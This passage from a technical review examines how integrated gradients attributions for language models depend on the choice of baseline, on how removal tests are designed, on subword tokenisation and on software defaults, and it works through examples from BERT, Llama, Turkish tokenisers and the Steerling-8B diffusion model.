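The bent paths also do poorly on the completeness check. Sinha Roy and Kundu found that, for DistilBERT on SST2, the median gap between the summed scores and the change in output was 25 per cent for their method and 33 per cent for the earlier one. Sanyal and Ren had reported an average gap of 4.9 per cent for the earlier method on the same model and dataset. Both of Sinha Roy and Kundu's figures are far above the usual limit of 5 per cent, so these scores may be poor estimates of the path integrals.

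A smaller gap does not guarantee a better removal score. When Sanyal and Ren increased the steps for ordinary integrated gradients from 10 to 300, the gap shrank from 8.1 to 0.7 per cent, but the log-odds score worsened slightly, from −0.984 to −0.940.

### What the model returns at the baseline

Sinha Roy and Kundu justify the mask partly by measuring the model's output on texts made up entirely of one token:

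| Length of text | 1 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, all mask | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Output, all padding | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

They don't name the model or the kind of output, but values above 1 can't be probabilities and are presumably logits. If the output on a 100-token review were 3, the scores would add up to 2.93 with the mask baseline and 1.88 with the padding baseline. At length 1, the two baselines' outputs are equally far from zero. The advice to choose a baseline with a near-zero output can therefore lead to different choices for short and long texts, even with the same model.

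The advice is also a poor guide to which map will do best in a removal test. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) compared zero, mask, pad and mean baselines on BERTAgent, a RoBERTa-based model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, the capacity to set and pursue goals. The mean baseline (the average embedding) had the highest output of the four on longer texts. Yet it did as well in the removal tests as the zero baseline, whose output was closest to zero at nearly all lengths.

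Aghababaei and colleagues compared four baselines using 300 steps and four collections of English text: tweets about COVID-19, sentences from IMDB reviews, accounts of verbal aggression, and very short tweets. When they removed varying shares of the words, the baselines differed only slightly, but the mask was consistently the worst, by a statistically significant margin. The other three were about equal, and the researchers chose the zero baseline. The mask had the smallest completeness gap, so its scores were the most accurate numerically even though it did worst in the removal tests.

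This contradicts Enguehard's finding that the mask helped RoBERTa greatly. The tasks differ, since BERTAgent predicts a rating rather than a class, and the way words are ranked may also matter. Aghababaei and colleagues removed the words with the largest absolute scores, whereas Sanyal and Ren's definitions, which Enguehard follows, don't mention absolute values. If padding finds the right words but often gives them the wrong sign, as the zero baseline seemed to do with planted shortcuts on BERT, ranking by absolute value would hide that defect. Neither study tests this explanation.

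The sequential method also did less well on BERTAgent. When Aghababaei and colleagues ran it with a zero baseline, it improved on ordinary integrated gradients only in comprehensiveness, and only for texts of up to ten tokens. On the short tweets, it took 4.7 seconds per text, compared with 0.45 seconds for ordinary integrated gradients.

Baselines can also be compared inside a model, without removing words. In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) apply integrated gradients to the attention and feed-forward parts of each BERT layer, then check whether the combined scores agree with scores for the whole layer. Agreement was best when the attention baseline set every token to the embedding of the token whose output they were explaining. The feed-forward baseline made little difference. This tests internal consistency, and the scores could agree without reflecting what the model uses. The best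 attention baseline also forces a token's score for its own output to zero, so Suzuki and colleagues have to estimate that score separately.

### When the test shares the baseline's token

A removal test must either replace the missing words or close the gap they leave. If it replaces them with the same token the baseline uses, the test may favour that baseline, as happened with blurring in the tests on photographs.

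Gradient times input is a useful control in Enguehard's results. It has no separate baseline, so its map should be the same in the padding runs and the mask runs. Its comprehensiveness for BERT on SST2 is 0.092 in both, but its log-odds score is −0.454 in the padding runs and −0.263 in the mask runs, and the difference is even larger on IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes. This is probably because Enguehard replaced words with whichever token served as the baseline. The log-odds scores therefore reflect a change in the test as well as in the maps, so comprehensiveness and sufficiency are safer measures for comparing baselines.

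Deleting words avoids this overlap but creates ungrammatical fragments, which are also off-distribution. The output may fall because the model can't handle a fragment, whichever words are missing. So a comprehensiveness of 0.4 is hard to interpret without the score for deleting the same number of random words.

### Comparing with random words

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, add this control and repeat the test with different ways of removing words. They keep the top 20 per cent of tokens, remove or replace the rest, and compute

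$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(\text{kept}) - s(\text{empty})}{s(\text{full}) - s(\text{empty})}$$

where s is the model's score for its prediction. They then do the same with 50 random sets of tokens of equal size. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that the map's tokens beat, so a useless map should score about 50 per cent.

In one worked example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 and an empty text 0.50, and the attribution map selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting all the other tokens lowers the score to 0.72, which is still 0.22 above the empty text, compared with 0.28 for the full sentence, so retention is 0.22/0.28 = 0.79. Replacing the other tokens with ones drawn from other texts, a method called retrieval infill, gives a score of 0.61 and a retention of 0.39. For the same map and sentence, the win rate is 92 per cent with deletion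 and 68 per cent with infill.

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven generative models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks, using 500 texts for each. They took attribution maps from attention weights and plain gradients. Deletion and infill disagreed most for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where models judge whether one sentence follows from another. The attention map had a win rate of 86.4 per cent with deletion but 42.6 per cent, worse than chance, with infill.

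Most discrepancies were smaller. Basu and Chakraborty count a win rate above 55 per cent as positive evidence, and changing how words were removed moved 5 of 28 attention results across that threshold. Deletion usually gave higher win rates than infill on short texts. On the long IMDB reviews, infill gave higher win rates for four of the seven models, perhaps because deleting 80 per cent of a long review damages it badly.

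When tokens were deleted, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and map did worse than random tokens. Raw comprehensiveness would not have shown this, because removing almost any words lowers the output.

In a smaller test on GPT-2, attention maps on SST2 had a win rate of 59.8 per cent when words were deleted, 13.4 per cent when they were replaced with padding and 12.9 per cent when they were replaced with an unknown-word token. Basu and Chakraborty say that such replacement tokens produce degenerate outputs in models that generate text from left to right. Log-odds tests that replace words with padding, such as Sanyal and Ren's, may therefore be unsuitable for these models.

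Basu and Chakraborty did not test integrated gradients on the generative models. They left it out for those with 7 billion parameters or more because of its memory use, and ran it only on BERT, with five datasets. On SST2, its top words retained more of the prediction than the plain gradient's (0.49 compared with 0.39), but on IMDB they retained much less (0.15 compared with 0.52). It did not beat random words significantly for a single text on any of the five datasets, although they elsewhere describe its results on BERT-type models as strong.

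This zero is weaker evidence than it looks. For BERT, the test compares each text's tokens with 100 random sets, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. Basu and Chakraborty then correct for testing hundreds of texts at once. With 500 texts and their threshold of 0.10, no text can count as significant after the correction unless at least 50 do. Integrated gradients could have beaten every random set on 49 texts, when about five would be expected by chance, and still have scored zero.

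### Keeping the same number of words

Some newer tests avoid the fixed cut-off of 20 per cent by treating each score as a probability. A word with a score of 0.9 stays in the text nine times out of ten, and one with a score of 0.1 stays once in ten. The tester compares the resulting change in the model's next-token probabilities with the change caused by blanking out the whole text. This gives two measures, and higher is better for both. Soft sufficiency is the share of the blanking effect that the retained words prevent. Soft comprehensiveness uses each score as the probability of removing the word instead, and measures how much of the blanking effect appears.

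*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that this favours maps with large scores overall. On IMDB with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept an expected 80 words, while integrated gradients kept 18. Random scores also did better on soft sufficiency, 0.132 to 0.089, but only because the model saw more of the review.

Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power chosen so that all maps keep the same expected share of the words. For a four-word text with scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the expected number of words kept is 1.6. To keep one word on average, the power has to be about 2.3, which turns the scores into roughly 0.79, 0.20, 0.01 and 0.01. The order of the scores stays the same, and the map can now be compared fairly with others adjusted to the same share. They repeat this for shares from 5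 to 95 per cent and report the area under the resulting curve.

They tested integrated gradients on three generative models and five tasks, two of which involved free text generation. The table gives the averages over the tasks.

| Model | Soft sufficiency, integrated gradients | Soft sufficiency, random | Soft comprehensiveness, integrated gradients | Soft comprehensiveness, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
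| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.504 | 0.427 | 0.864 | 0.779 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.458 | 0.365 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.601 | 0.510 | 0.366 | 0.377 |

When the number of words is equal, integrated gradients beats random scores on sufficiency for all three models. It clearly beats them on comprehensiveness only for the smaller Llama model, and even for that model, random scores did slightly better on both film-review datasets.

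A conventional deletion test shows the same asymmetry. Huang and Chan found that removing words from IMDB reviews in order of their integrated gradients scores changed the predicted label less often than removing random words, on both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral. But adding words back in order of those scores restored the label much sooner than using random scores. The top words are enough for the model to reach its answer, but it can also reach that answer without them, as one would expect if long reviews repeat their verdict with words like "superb" and "masterpiece".

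Attention may contribute too, because a model can shift its attention to other words when some are removed. Huang and Chan repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B with the attention weights frozen at their original values. Integrated gradients then beat random scores on comprehensiveness for both film-review datasets. This suggests that some of the removed words did matter in the original computation, although people don't use the model with its attention frozen.

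In Huang and Chan's test on Llama 3.1 8B, integrated gradients took about ten times as long as gradient times input, but had the same average sufficiency and slightly lower comprehensiveness. However, they used only 16 steps, fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues found necessary, and did not state the baseline. They also replaced removed words with zero vectors, which could favour a zero baseline over others. Neither they nor Basu and Chakraborty compared baselines for integrated gradients, so it is unknown whether the mask's advantage in Enguehard's results would hold with a random control and a second way of removing words.

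## Words split into pieces

The planted shortcuts were single entries in the vocabulary, so no tokeniser split them, but ordinary words can be split. A model may receive "unwatchable" as three tokens, and integrated gradients then gives three scores, while the person reading the map wants one. How the user combines the scores can change which word ranks first.

### Why the cuts follow frequency

Tokenisers learn their pieces from statistics. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2024) describes the main methods. Byte-pair encoding starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new piece.

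Suppose a tiny training text contains "until" 8 times, "unit" 3 times, "unto" twice and "untie" once. The letters "u" and "n" appear together 14 times, more often than any other pair, so the tokeniser merges them into a new piece, "un". The most frequent pair is then "un" and "t", with 11 occurrences, and after that "unt" and "i", with 9. The tokeniser now cuts "untie" into "unti" and "e" because "until" is so common in the text, whereas a person would cut it into "un" and "tie".

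WordPiece, which BERT uses, also merges pairs, but picks those that most raise the likelihood of the training text. The unigram method starts with a large vocabulary and removes pieces until it reaches a target size. None of these methods uses information about meaning. Common words tend to stay whole, while rare words, names and long inflected forms end up in pieces.

Truong and colleagues took 2,089 English words with a negating prefix or suffix, such as "unintended", and counted how often each tokeniser kept the affix as a separate piece. BERT's tokeniser did so for 52 per cent of the words, RoBERTa's and GPT-2's for 61, Llama-2's for 66, GPT-4's for 67 and T5's for 75. In most failures, the affix became part of a longer piece, as when the "il" in "illogical" became part of "ill".

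Tokenisers can split the same word very differently. BERT's tokeniser splits the geological term "anticlinal" into "anti", "clin" and "al", GPT-2's into "antic", "l" and "inal", and Llama-2's into "ant", "ic", "l" and "inal". An attribution map for GPT-2 cannot give a score to the "anti" in this word, because the model does not receive it as a separate token.

### From pieces to a word

In an invented example, word A is one token with a score of 0.30. Word B is split into three pieces with scores of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05. Word C is split into two pieces with scores of 0.50 and −0.45.

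| Rule for combining pieces | Word A | Word B | Word C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.05 | B |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | A |
| Maximum | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | C |
| L2 norm | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.67 | C |

Every row uses the same model, text, baseline and piece scores, yet each of the three words ranks first under at least one rule. Word C ranks first under two rules and last under the other two.

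The six piece scores add up to 0.75, which by completeness is the output on the text minus the output on the baseline. Only summing each word's piece scores preserves this total, but opposite scores then cancel. Word C, with a score of 0.05, looks almost irrelevant, although one of its pieces has the largest score in the text and another has a score nearly as large with the opposite sign. That may be right if the second piece corrects a misleading effect of the first, but a reader who sees only the word's score can't tell it from a word that the model ignores.

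Averaging the attributions of a word's pieces lowers the word's score when it is split into more pieces, even if its total contribution is the same. A name that contributes 0.40 in total scores 0.40 as one token but 0.08 as five. A developer checking whether a classifier relies on names would then find common names near the top of the ranking and rare names, which tend to be split into more pieces, near the bottom, even if the classifier relies on both equally.

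Taking the maximum assumes that one piece's score can represent the whole word. It errs in the opposite direction, favouring words with more pieces because each piece is another chance of a high score. If piece scores were random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a one-piece word would score 0 on average, a three-piece word about 0.08 and a twelve-piece word about 0.16. The maximum also ignores pieces with negative scores. The norm counts them, but it discards their sign and never falls when another piece is added.

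Noise also widens the spread of the sum, in proportion to the square root of the number of pieces, though it doesn't shift the average. A word split into twelve pieces therefore lands at the very top or bottom of the ranking more often than it should. If the user has already reduced each token's row of numbers to a norm, the sum is also biased upward. Twelve irrelevant pieces with a norm of 0.05 each add up to 0.60, twice the score of word A.

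These distortions matter most where words have many pieces. Altinok (2026), in *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale*, trained tokenisers with different vocabulary sizes on Turkish, a language that builds long words by adding suffixes to a stem. The word "evlerimizden" ("from our houses") consists of "ev" (house) and suffixes for the plural, "our" and "from". With the smallest vocabularies it became twelve single letters, and with middle-sized ones it became "ev", "lerimiz" and "den", or just "ev" and "lerimizden". The averages, over training texts of three sizes, were:

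| Entries in the vocabulary | Pieces per word |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 6.3 to 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.6 to 3.9 |
| 20,000 | 2.0 to 2.3 |
| 32,000 | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| 52,000 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| 128,000 | 1.1 to 1.2 |

These figures need some caution, because Altinok also reports that several of the tokenisers, including some with 128,000 entries, split the words of a separate test list into about 18 pieces each. Whatever the exact figures, when a multilingual model's vocabulary covers one language less well than another, the mean will tend to understate the attributions of words in the poorly covered language, and the maximum or a sum of norms will tend to overstate them.

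### What researchers do in practice

Published work follows no common rule for combining token scores into word scores. Ghosh (2025), in *Explaining News Bias Detection*, compared two classifiers that flag biased sentences in news articles. He summed the tokens' SHAP values within each word, because summing preserves the total, and ranked words by their average absolute score across the texts. Words such as "heartlessness" and "flippantly" came near the top for one classifier. Tokenisers probably split such rare words, so their rank depends partly on the decision to sum.

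The sum and the maximum gave similar results in Eshuijs and colleagues' test with actors' names. But most of those names were split into several pieces, so the test did not compare heavily split words with whole ones.

In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trained a small network to predict which tokens people would mark as important, using BERT's attention weights as input. People mark whole words, so he copied each word's label to all its pieces. A four-piece word therefore counts four times when he scores a method token by token. In each film-review sentence, methods with continuous scores, including integrated gradients, could mark only their top three tokens as important, so they could not find all of a four-piece word that people had marked. Mihaila's own network used a threshold instead of a fixed number of tokens, which may explain some of its advantage. The comparison measures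 agreement with people, which is plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Scoring larger units, such as sentences, avoids part of the difficulty, because a sentence's total doesn't depend on how the credit is divided among its pieces. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) added up the token scores within each sentence, for both SHAP and integrated gradients, and noted that this is justified only for methods whose scores sum to the output.

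The stability test compared pairs of classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. With SHAP and BERT on film reviews, the two classifiers had the same top quarter of sentences for 53 per cent of the texts, and the same top quarter of tokens for none of them. For integrated gradients, sentences also agreed better than tokens in most cases. But the maps of a trained and an untrained model also overlapped more for sentences than for tokens, which is a bad sign because an untrained model has learned nothing about the task. Chance may contribute to both results, since a text has few sentences and two selections of the top quarter are fairly likely to coincide.

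Sentence highlights did not clearly help people either. Zafar and colleagues asked paid annotators to label film reviews as positive or negative. The annotators were right 87 per cent of the time without highlights, 84 per cent with highlighted sentences and 80 per cent with highlighted tokens.

### Adding up does not undo the cut

With integrated gradients, scoring a split word as a single unit gives exactly the sum of its pieces' scores, because the method adds up the same slopes along the same path. That sum can still depend on how many pieces the word has, so it may differ from the score the word would have had as one token.

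Suppose a model outputs 1 only when a text contains both a certain name and the word "French". If the name is one token, the output can be written as the product of two variables, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros assigns ½ to each. If the name is split into two pieces and both are required, the output is a product of three variables, and each gets ⅓. The name's total rises to ⅔ and the share for "French" falls to ⅓, although the two models respond identically to the name and "French". With five required pieces, the name's total is ⅚.

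Shapley values give the same results for the separate pieces, but users can avoid this by adding or removing all the name's pieces together. The name and "French" then get ½ each. Zafar and colleagues distinguish this direct calculation from the indirect one, which adds up token scores afterwards. Captum lets users define their own units for some methods.

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives real examples from a different attribution method. DePass splits the model's internal vectors into one part per input token and carries the parts through the layers, keeping the attention weights and neuron activations at their original values. At the end, the parts add up to the target's logit. To score a word, Hong and colleagues treat all its pieces as one part from the start, and they compare this with scoring the pieces separately.

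| Name | Scores of the pieces | Their sum | Scored as one word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalonia | 6.16, 1.27 | 7.43 | 6.38 |
| Danielle | −0.01, 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.85 |
| Darrieus | 2.00, 2.69, 1.36 | 6.05 | 4.12 |

The logit does not change, so when a name's score falls, the other words' scores rise by the same total. In "Catalonia belongs to the continent of", scoring "Catalonia" as one word lowers its score by 1.05 and raises the scores of "belongs", "to", "the", "continent" and "of" by roughly 0.2 each.

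The cause is the softmax that DePass uses to divide each neuron's output among the parts, which gives a share even to parts that have no effect on the neuron. Attention and normalisation act on each part in proportion, so merging two parts makes no difference there. If a name split into three pieces appears with five other tokens, and none of the eight affects the neuron, the three pieces together receive three eighths of its output. Merged into one part, the name receives only a sixth. Merging can also increase a name's share when two of its pieces reinforce each other, which may be why "Danielle" gains.

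Hong and colleagues also tried a purely linear division, which should make the two ways of scoring a word agree. It did worse in a removal test on Llama-2 7B, where masking the highest-scoring tenth of tokens reduced the probability of the right answer by 59 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for the softmax. So consistency between pieces and words doesn't guarantee that a method finds the tokens that matter.

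These two prompts were chosen as illustrations, and their scores are not integrated gradients, but they show that the gap can be large, about a third of the score for "Darrieus". Attributions can also have larger problems than split words. For the prompt "grape: purple, banana: yellow, apple:" and the target "red", Hong and colleagues' normalised integrated gradients scores are 0.98 for the colon after "banana" and 0.00 for every word, split or whole, so no rule for combining pieces could make them useful.

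Enguehard's sequential method, which masks one unit at a time, has a different problem. If the unit is a token, masking one piece of a name leaves the rest in the input, and "Catal" without "onia" may be enough for the model to recognise the name. Every piece could then get a low score even though the prediction depends on the name.

### Length and position stay in the baseline

A baseline of zeros, padding or masks replaces each token's vector but keeps the number and order of the tokens. It has to, because the formula subtracts the baseline from the input, which requires both to have the same shape. The baseline therefore still gives the model information about the text's length.

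Suppose a classifier has learned that long reviews are usually positive, and adds 0.01 to the logit for every token. A review of 100 tokens gets 1.0 from its length alone, and so does its baseline, which is equally long. These contributions cancel in F(x) − F(x′), so the scores leave out the effect of length. They correctly measure what the words add to a blank text of equal length, but a developer can't use them to find out why long reviews come out positive.

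The same applies to how finely the tokeniser split the words. A fully masked text reveals only the total number of pieces. If the baseline keeps part of the text, such as a template around the user's words, it also reveals the number of pieces in each gap. Five masks between "directed by" and a full stop suggest a rarer name than one mask would. If a model uses the name's rarity as evidence, the baseline already contains part of that evidence, and the name's pieces get no credit for that part.

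Users can measure the effect of length by running the model on texts of various lengths made only of mask or padding tokens. In Sinha Roy and Kundu's test, the output on padding was 0.43 higher for 100 tokens than for 50, while the output on masks hardly changed. If a finer tokenisation split a 50-token text into 100 tokens and the output on the text itself stayed the same, the scores would add up to 0.43 less with a padding baseline and to nearly the same total with a mask baseline. This favours the mask baseline for comparing texts of different lengths, at least on that model.

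### One string, two cuts

A tokeniser normally splits a given string in one way, but its vocabulary usually allows others. If the vocabulary contains "un", "tie", "unti" and "e", a user can supply the token numbers directly to feed the model "untie" as either "un" + "tie" or "unti" + "e". Different splits can also occur by accident, because some tokenisers treat a space as part of the word that follows it, so the same word can be split differently at the start of a text and in the middle.

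Comparing the maps of two cuts looks like a clean way to test how tokenisation affects attribution, since the text is the same. But it is not the same input. The model receives different embeddings in different positions, and it saw one of the two cuts far more often during training. Write x₁ and x₂ for the two inputs and x′₁ and x′₂ for their baselines. By completeness, the difference between the totals of the two maps is

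$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x_2)-\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x_1)=\big[F(x_2)-F(x_1)\big]-\big[F(x'_2)-F(x'_1)\big]$$

Suppose the model outputs 3.0 on a text and 0.5 on its baseline with the usual tokenisation, and 2.2 and 0.9 with a finer one. The attributions then sum to 2.5 and 1.3. Of the 1.2 drop, 0.8 comes from the model's lower output on the text and 0.4 from its higher output on the longer baseline. A reader who saw only the two attribution maps might blame the attribution method for the whole drop.

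Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, describe a similar difficulty with editing text. An edit can change the explanation indirectly, by changing the prediction, and also directly, if it alters the number or position of the tokens. They consider separating the two effects a major challenge.

A fair comparison would therefore use the same model throughout, report its output for each way of splitting the text and for each baseline, and compare each word's score, summed over its pieces. It would be most informative on texts where the output hardly changes between splits. Even then, the attributions might differ because the model computed the same answer differently, so a removal test on each version would also be useful.

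### Negating affixes

The negating affixes can help show whether splitting a word badly harms the model itself or only the attribution map. Truong and colleagues first trained smaller models to recognise negated words. BERT kept the fewest affixes whole but recognised 94.0 per cent of these words, while ALBERT kept far more whole and recognised 93.3 per cent. A model can evidently learn what a word means from pieces that make no sense on their own.

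They then asked larger models the question, with two worked examples in the prompt. They asked it again with a hyphen after the prefix or before the suffix, as in "un-intended", which usually forces the tokeniser to keep the affix separate.

| Model | Affix kept whole | With hyphen | Negated words recognised | With hyphen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67% | 93% | 89.0% | 91.6% |
| Llama-2 13B | 66% | 98% | 76.7% | 95.6% |
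| Flan-T5-xxl | 75% | 97% | 85.5% | 94.8% |

Recognition improved for all three models, but the improvement may not come from the cut alone, because the hyphen also adds a character and draws attention to the affix. Truong and colleagues also report these results only for negated words, so a model that treated any hyphen as a sign of negation would do well. Their test with invented words suggests that the models did not do this. The models almost always classified words like "auto-roagly" correctly as not negated, but they recognised only 43 to 63 per cent of negated ones like "dis-roagly", so a cleanly separated affix was not enough without knowledge of the whole word.

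Truong and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the probability of Flan-T5-xxl's answer. When the model judged the sentiment of single words, affixes that turned a neutral or positive root into a negative word got high attribution scores. When it judged whether a word was negated, they saw no clear pattern. They showed one example each of an affix kept whole, merged into a longer piece, and broken up. They concluded that the model combines information from all of a word's pieces.

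The maps are selected examples, so they illustrate this conclusion more than they support it. The three examples also appear to be different words, since the tokeniser splits a given word in only one way, so any difference between their maps could be due to the words themselves rather than how they are split.

A related test gives a reason not to collect scores by piece. Truong and colleagues assembled 330 words that begin or end with a piece resembling a negating affix but are not negated. Flan-T5 classified 96 per cent of them correctly, and most of its errors were words such as "unidirectional", where its tokeniser splits off "un" as the first piece. Averaging the scores of "un" over many texts would mix its role in such words with its role in "unintended".

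### Turkish words under several vocabularies

Altinok trained a separate BERT-type model for each tokeniser and compared the models' attribution maps on sample sentences. One comparison uses integrated gradients on a sentence that ends in "karalıyordum" ("I was scribbling"). The models had to identify each word's part of speech, its grammatical features and its relation to the other words. Altinok used a zero baseline, took the L2 norm of each token's scores and combined the maps for the three tasks. She then summed the norms within each word and divided the total evenly among the word's pieces.

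The verb stood out with every tokeniser. Other words with informative suffixes became more prominent as the vocabulary grew from 2,000 to 52,000 entries, then less prominent at 128,000. Altinok takes this as a sign that the middle sizes give the most faithful explanations, with the verb's chain of suffixes as the main source of evidence.

Her way of combining the scores can't support the claim about suffixes. Every piece of a word gets the same final score, so the map would look the same whether the model relied on the stem or on the endings. Adding norms also tends to give higher scores to words with more pieces, and a small vocabulary is likely to cut a long verb into more pieces than its neighbours. This can't fully explain the verb's prominence, because the verb still dominates with the largest vocabulary, where most words are a single piece. The combined map also weights each task in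 proportion to the model's loss on it, so the tasks the model does worst have the most influence on the map.

Because each tokeniser comes with its own model, a difference between two maps could also reflect what each model learned. Comparing only one sentence cannot separate these causes. In a film review with the phrase "memnun etmedi" ("did not satisfy"), the highest scores went to the negative judgement in all five models, each with a different tokeniser. This suggests that the overall interpretation of a map can stay the same across tokenisers when the evidence in the text is strong.

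Another of Altinok's examples shows that a tidy map can mislead. The task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and this one contains the malformed word "kullanmabilen". LIME spread its weight over four pieces with the 2,000-entry vocabulary and concentrated it on two pieces with 32,000 entries. Altinok describes the second map as sharper and easier to interpret. Both maps highlight the word a linguist would pick, but both classifiers' answers had a correlation of 0.0 with the correct ones on this task, no better than giving every sentence the same answer.

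## Models that generate text

A generative model predicts one token, adds it to the text, and predicts the next token from the longer text. Integrated gradients still applies, because each prediction is a choice among the tokens in the vocabulary. But most generative models have no token that stands for missing text, many answers are several tokens long, and the model's own earlier output becomes part of its input.

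### No token means "nothing here"

Most generative models are trained to predict each token from all the tokens before it. The training text has no gaps, so the models don't learn an embedding for a missing token. A user of integrated gradients therefore has to choose a baseline embedding that either has some other meaning or was never trained.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, start the path from the end-of-sequence token, which normally marks the end of a document. A prompt full of these tokens is a series of document endings, so a model may ignore whatever came before. The zero vector has a different problem. When it was the baseline in the "Columbia" example from *Jacobian Scopes*, the scores fell roughly exponentially along the text. The paper links this to the "attention sink", many generative models' tendency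 to direct much of their attention to the first tokens, whatever those tokens are.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which the company Guide Labs published in August 2026, traces the problem to training, which never gives the model a meaningful blank. It sets two conditions for a faithful attribution, agreement and validity. Agreement means that the scores predict how the output changes when someone alters the input:

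$$|\Delta \ell - \hat{\Delta}\ell| \le \xi$$

Here Δℓ is the measured change in the logit, Δ̂ℓ is the change that the scores predict, and ξ is a tolerance set in advance. If "not" has a score of 2 and the tolerance is 0.5, replacing "not" with the blank must lower the logit by between 1.5 and 2.5.

Validity means that the model's training included such altered inputs. Without it, the measured change might only reflect how the model responds to unfamiliar inputs, even if the scores predict that change perfectly. Enguehard's sequential method can satisfy the first condition without satisfying validity, because its scores match the effect of replacing one word at a time whatever the baseline, including one that never appeared in training.

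### Steerling-8B and its trained mask

Guide Labs' Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model, which learns to restore text in which some tokens have been replaced with a mask. The mask is thus a blank that the model has seen in training. During training, each token is masked with probability t, which varies between 0 and 1, so the model, unlike BERT, sees texts ranging from nearly intact to nearly all masked. To write an answer, Steerling-8B starts with a block of 64 masks, fills them in step by step, and then moves on to the next block.

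Later training on instructions could have undone this. LLaDA, an earlier diffusion model, masks only the answer at this stage, so it isn't trained further on user questions with masked tokens. Guide Labs masked the question as well, specifically to keep input attribution valid.

Steerling's input scores come from integrated gradients with the mask embedding as the baseline. Guide Labs claim that this keeps the whole path within the training distribution. The claim holds for single masked tokens at the two ends of the path, but not for the points in between. Training either leaves a token's embedding unchanged or replaces it completely, so the model is never trained on a blend such as 40 per cent mask and 60 per cent "good".

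A trained mask doesn't guarantee that integrated gradients will match the effect of masking a token, either. Guide Labs define a token's attribution as the drop in the logit when a mask replaces that token alone. Their formula for integrated gradients doesn't specify what happens to the other tokens along the path. If the other tokens keep their real embeddings, the method is Enguehard's, and each score equals this drop, up to numerical error. If all the tokens move together, a token's score can differ greatly from the drop. Guide Labs also say that scores from some methods, including integrated gradients, may not match the effect of removing a word unless the model is close to linear.

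Guide Labs' four interpretability metrics measure a separate part of Steerling, which routes predictions through a set of concepts, so they don't test the input attribution scores. Some of these concepts are labelled in advance and others are learned without labels. One metric, for example, is the share of the logits' magnitude that passes through both kinds of concept together, which was 0.89 after instruction training. For input attribution, Guide Labs show an example map and rely on the argument from training. They also offer Steerling through their own product, so they have an interest in presenting it favourably. Planted shortcuts or a removal test with a random control could show whether the mask works better as a baseline than zeros or padding on this model.

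The trained mask does not help explain a different model, and switching to Steerling means accepting lower benchmark scores. After instruction training, Steerling averaged 33.6 per cent on six benchmarks, compared with 54.7 for LLaDA and 55.4 for Llama 3, both of similar size. Guide Labs point out that Steerling used much less computation in training.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) had already proposed adding masks during fine-tuning, so that masked text becomes a normal input for a model like BERT. The aim was to improve methods that mask words and measure the change in output. The paper also uses a statistical test for off-distribution inputs to check that the training worked, which is stronger evidence of validity than a description of the training. However, the approach requires fine-tuning the model, so the resulting maps describe the fine-tuned model rather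 than the original.

Diffusion models also allow a separate attribution map for each generation step. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* applies integrated gradients to the activations of a chosen layer, using that layer's activations without the prompt as the baseline. At each step, the scores over all positions add up to the effect of inserting the prompt. The prompt tokens' scores alone need not add up to this total. Positions in the answer can account for some of it, because earlier layers may already have moved information there from the prompt.

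### When a default picks token 0

A software default can set the baseline without the user noticing. Captum's default baseline is zero, which is the zero vector if the user applies integrated gradients directly to the embeddings. In Captum's version that takes token IDs as input and computes the gradients at the embedding layer, zero is read as a token ID, so the baseline is the embedding of token 0 at every position.

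BERT's vocabulary assigns number 0 to padding, so the default gives BERT a padding baseline. Other vocabularies use the number differently:

| Vocabulary | Token number 0 |
|---|---|
| BERT | Padding |
| Gemma 3 | Padding |
| GPT-2 | Exclamation mark |
| Llama 2 | Unknown token |
| Llama 3 | Exclamation mark |
| Qwen 3 | Exclamation mark |

With Llama 3, this default would compare "The movie was good!" with a row of exclamation marks. The sentence's own exclamation mark would score exactly zero, even if the model treats it as strong evidence of enthusiasm, and the completeness check would not reveal the mistake. In Steerling's vocabulary, padding is token 100,277 and the mask is token 100,280, so a user who relied on the default would not be using the mask, which is the model's built-in blank.

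Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh (2025) used such a baseline in *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*. They computed how much each word contributed to a model's prediction of the next word, then used these scores to predict the brain activity of 147 people listening to the same stories. They also used layer conductance, an extension of integrated gradients that measures how much of the attribution passes through each layer, with a baseline in which every token number was 0.

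They used GPT-2, Llama 2 and Phi-2. The vocabularies of GPT-2 and Phi-2 both start with the exclamation mark, so the baseline was a row of exclamation marks for those two models and a row of unknown tokens for Llama 2. This difference in baselines could partly explain why the models' layer profiles differ.

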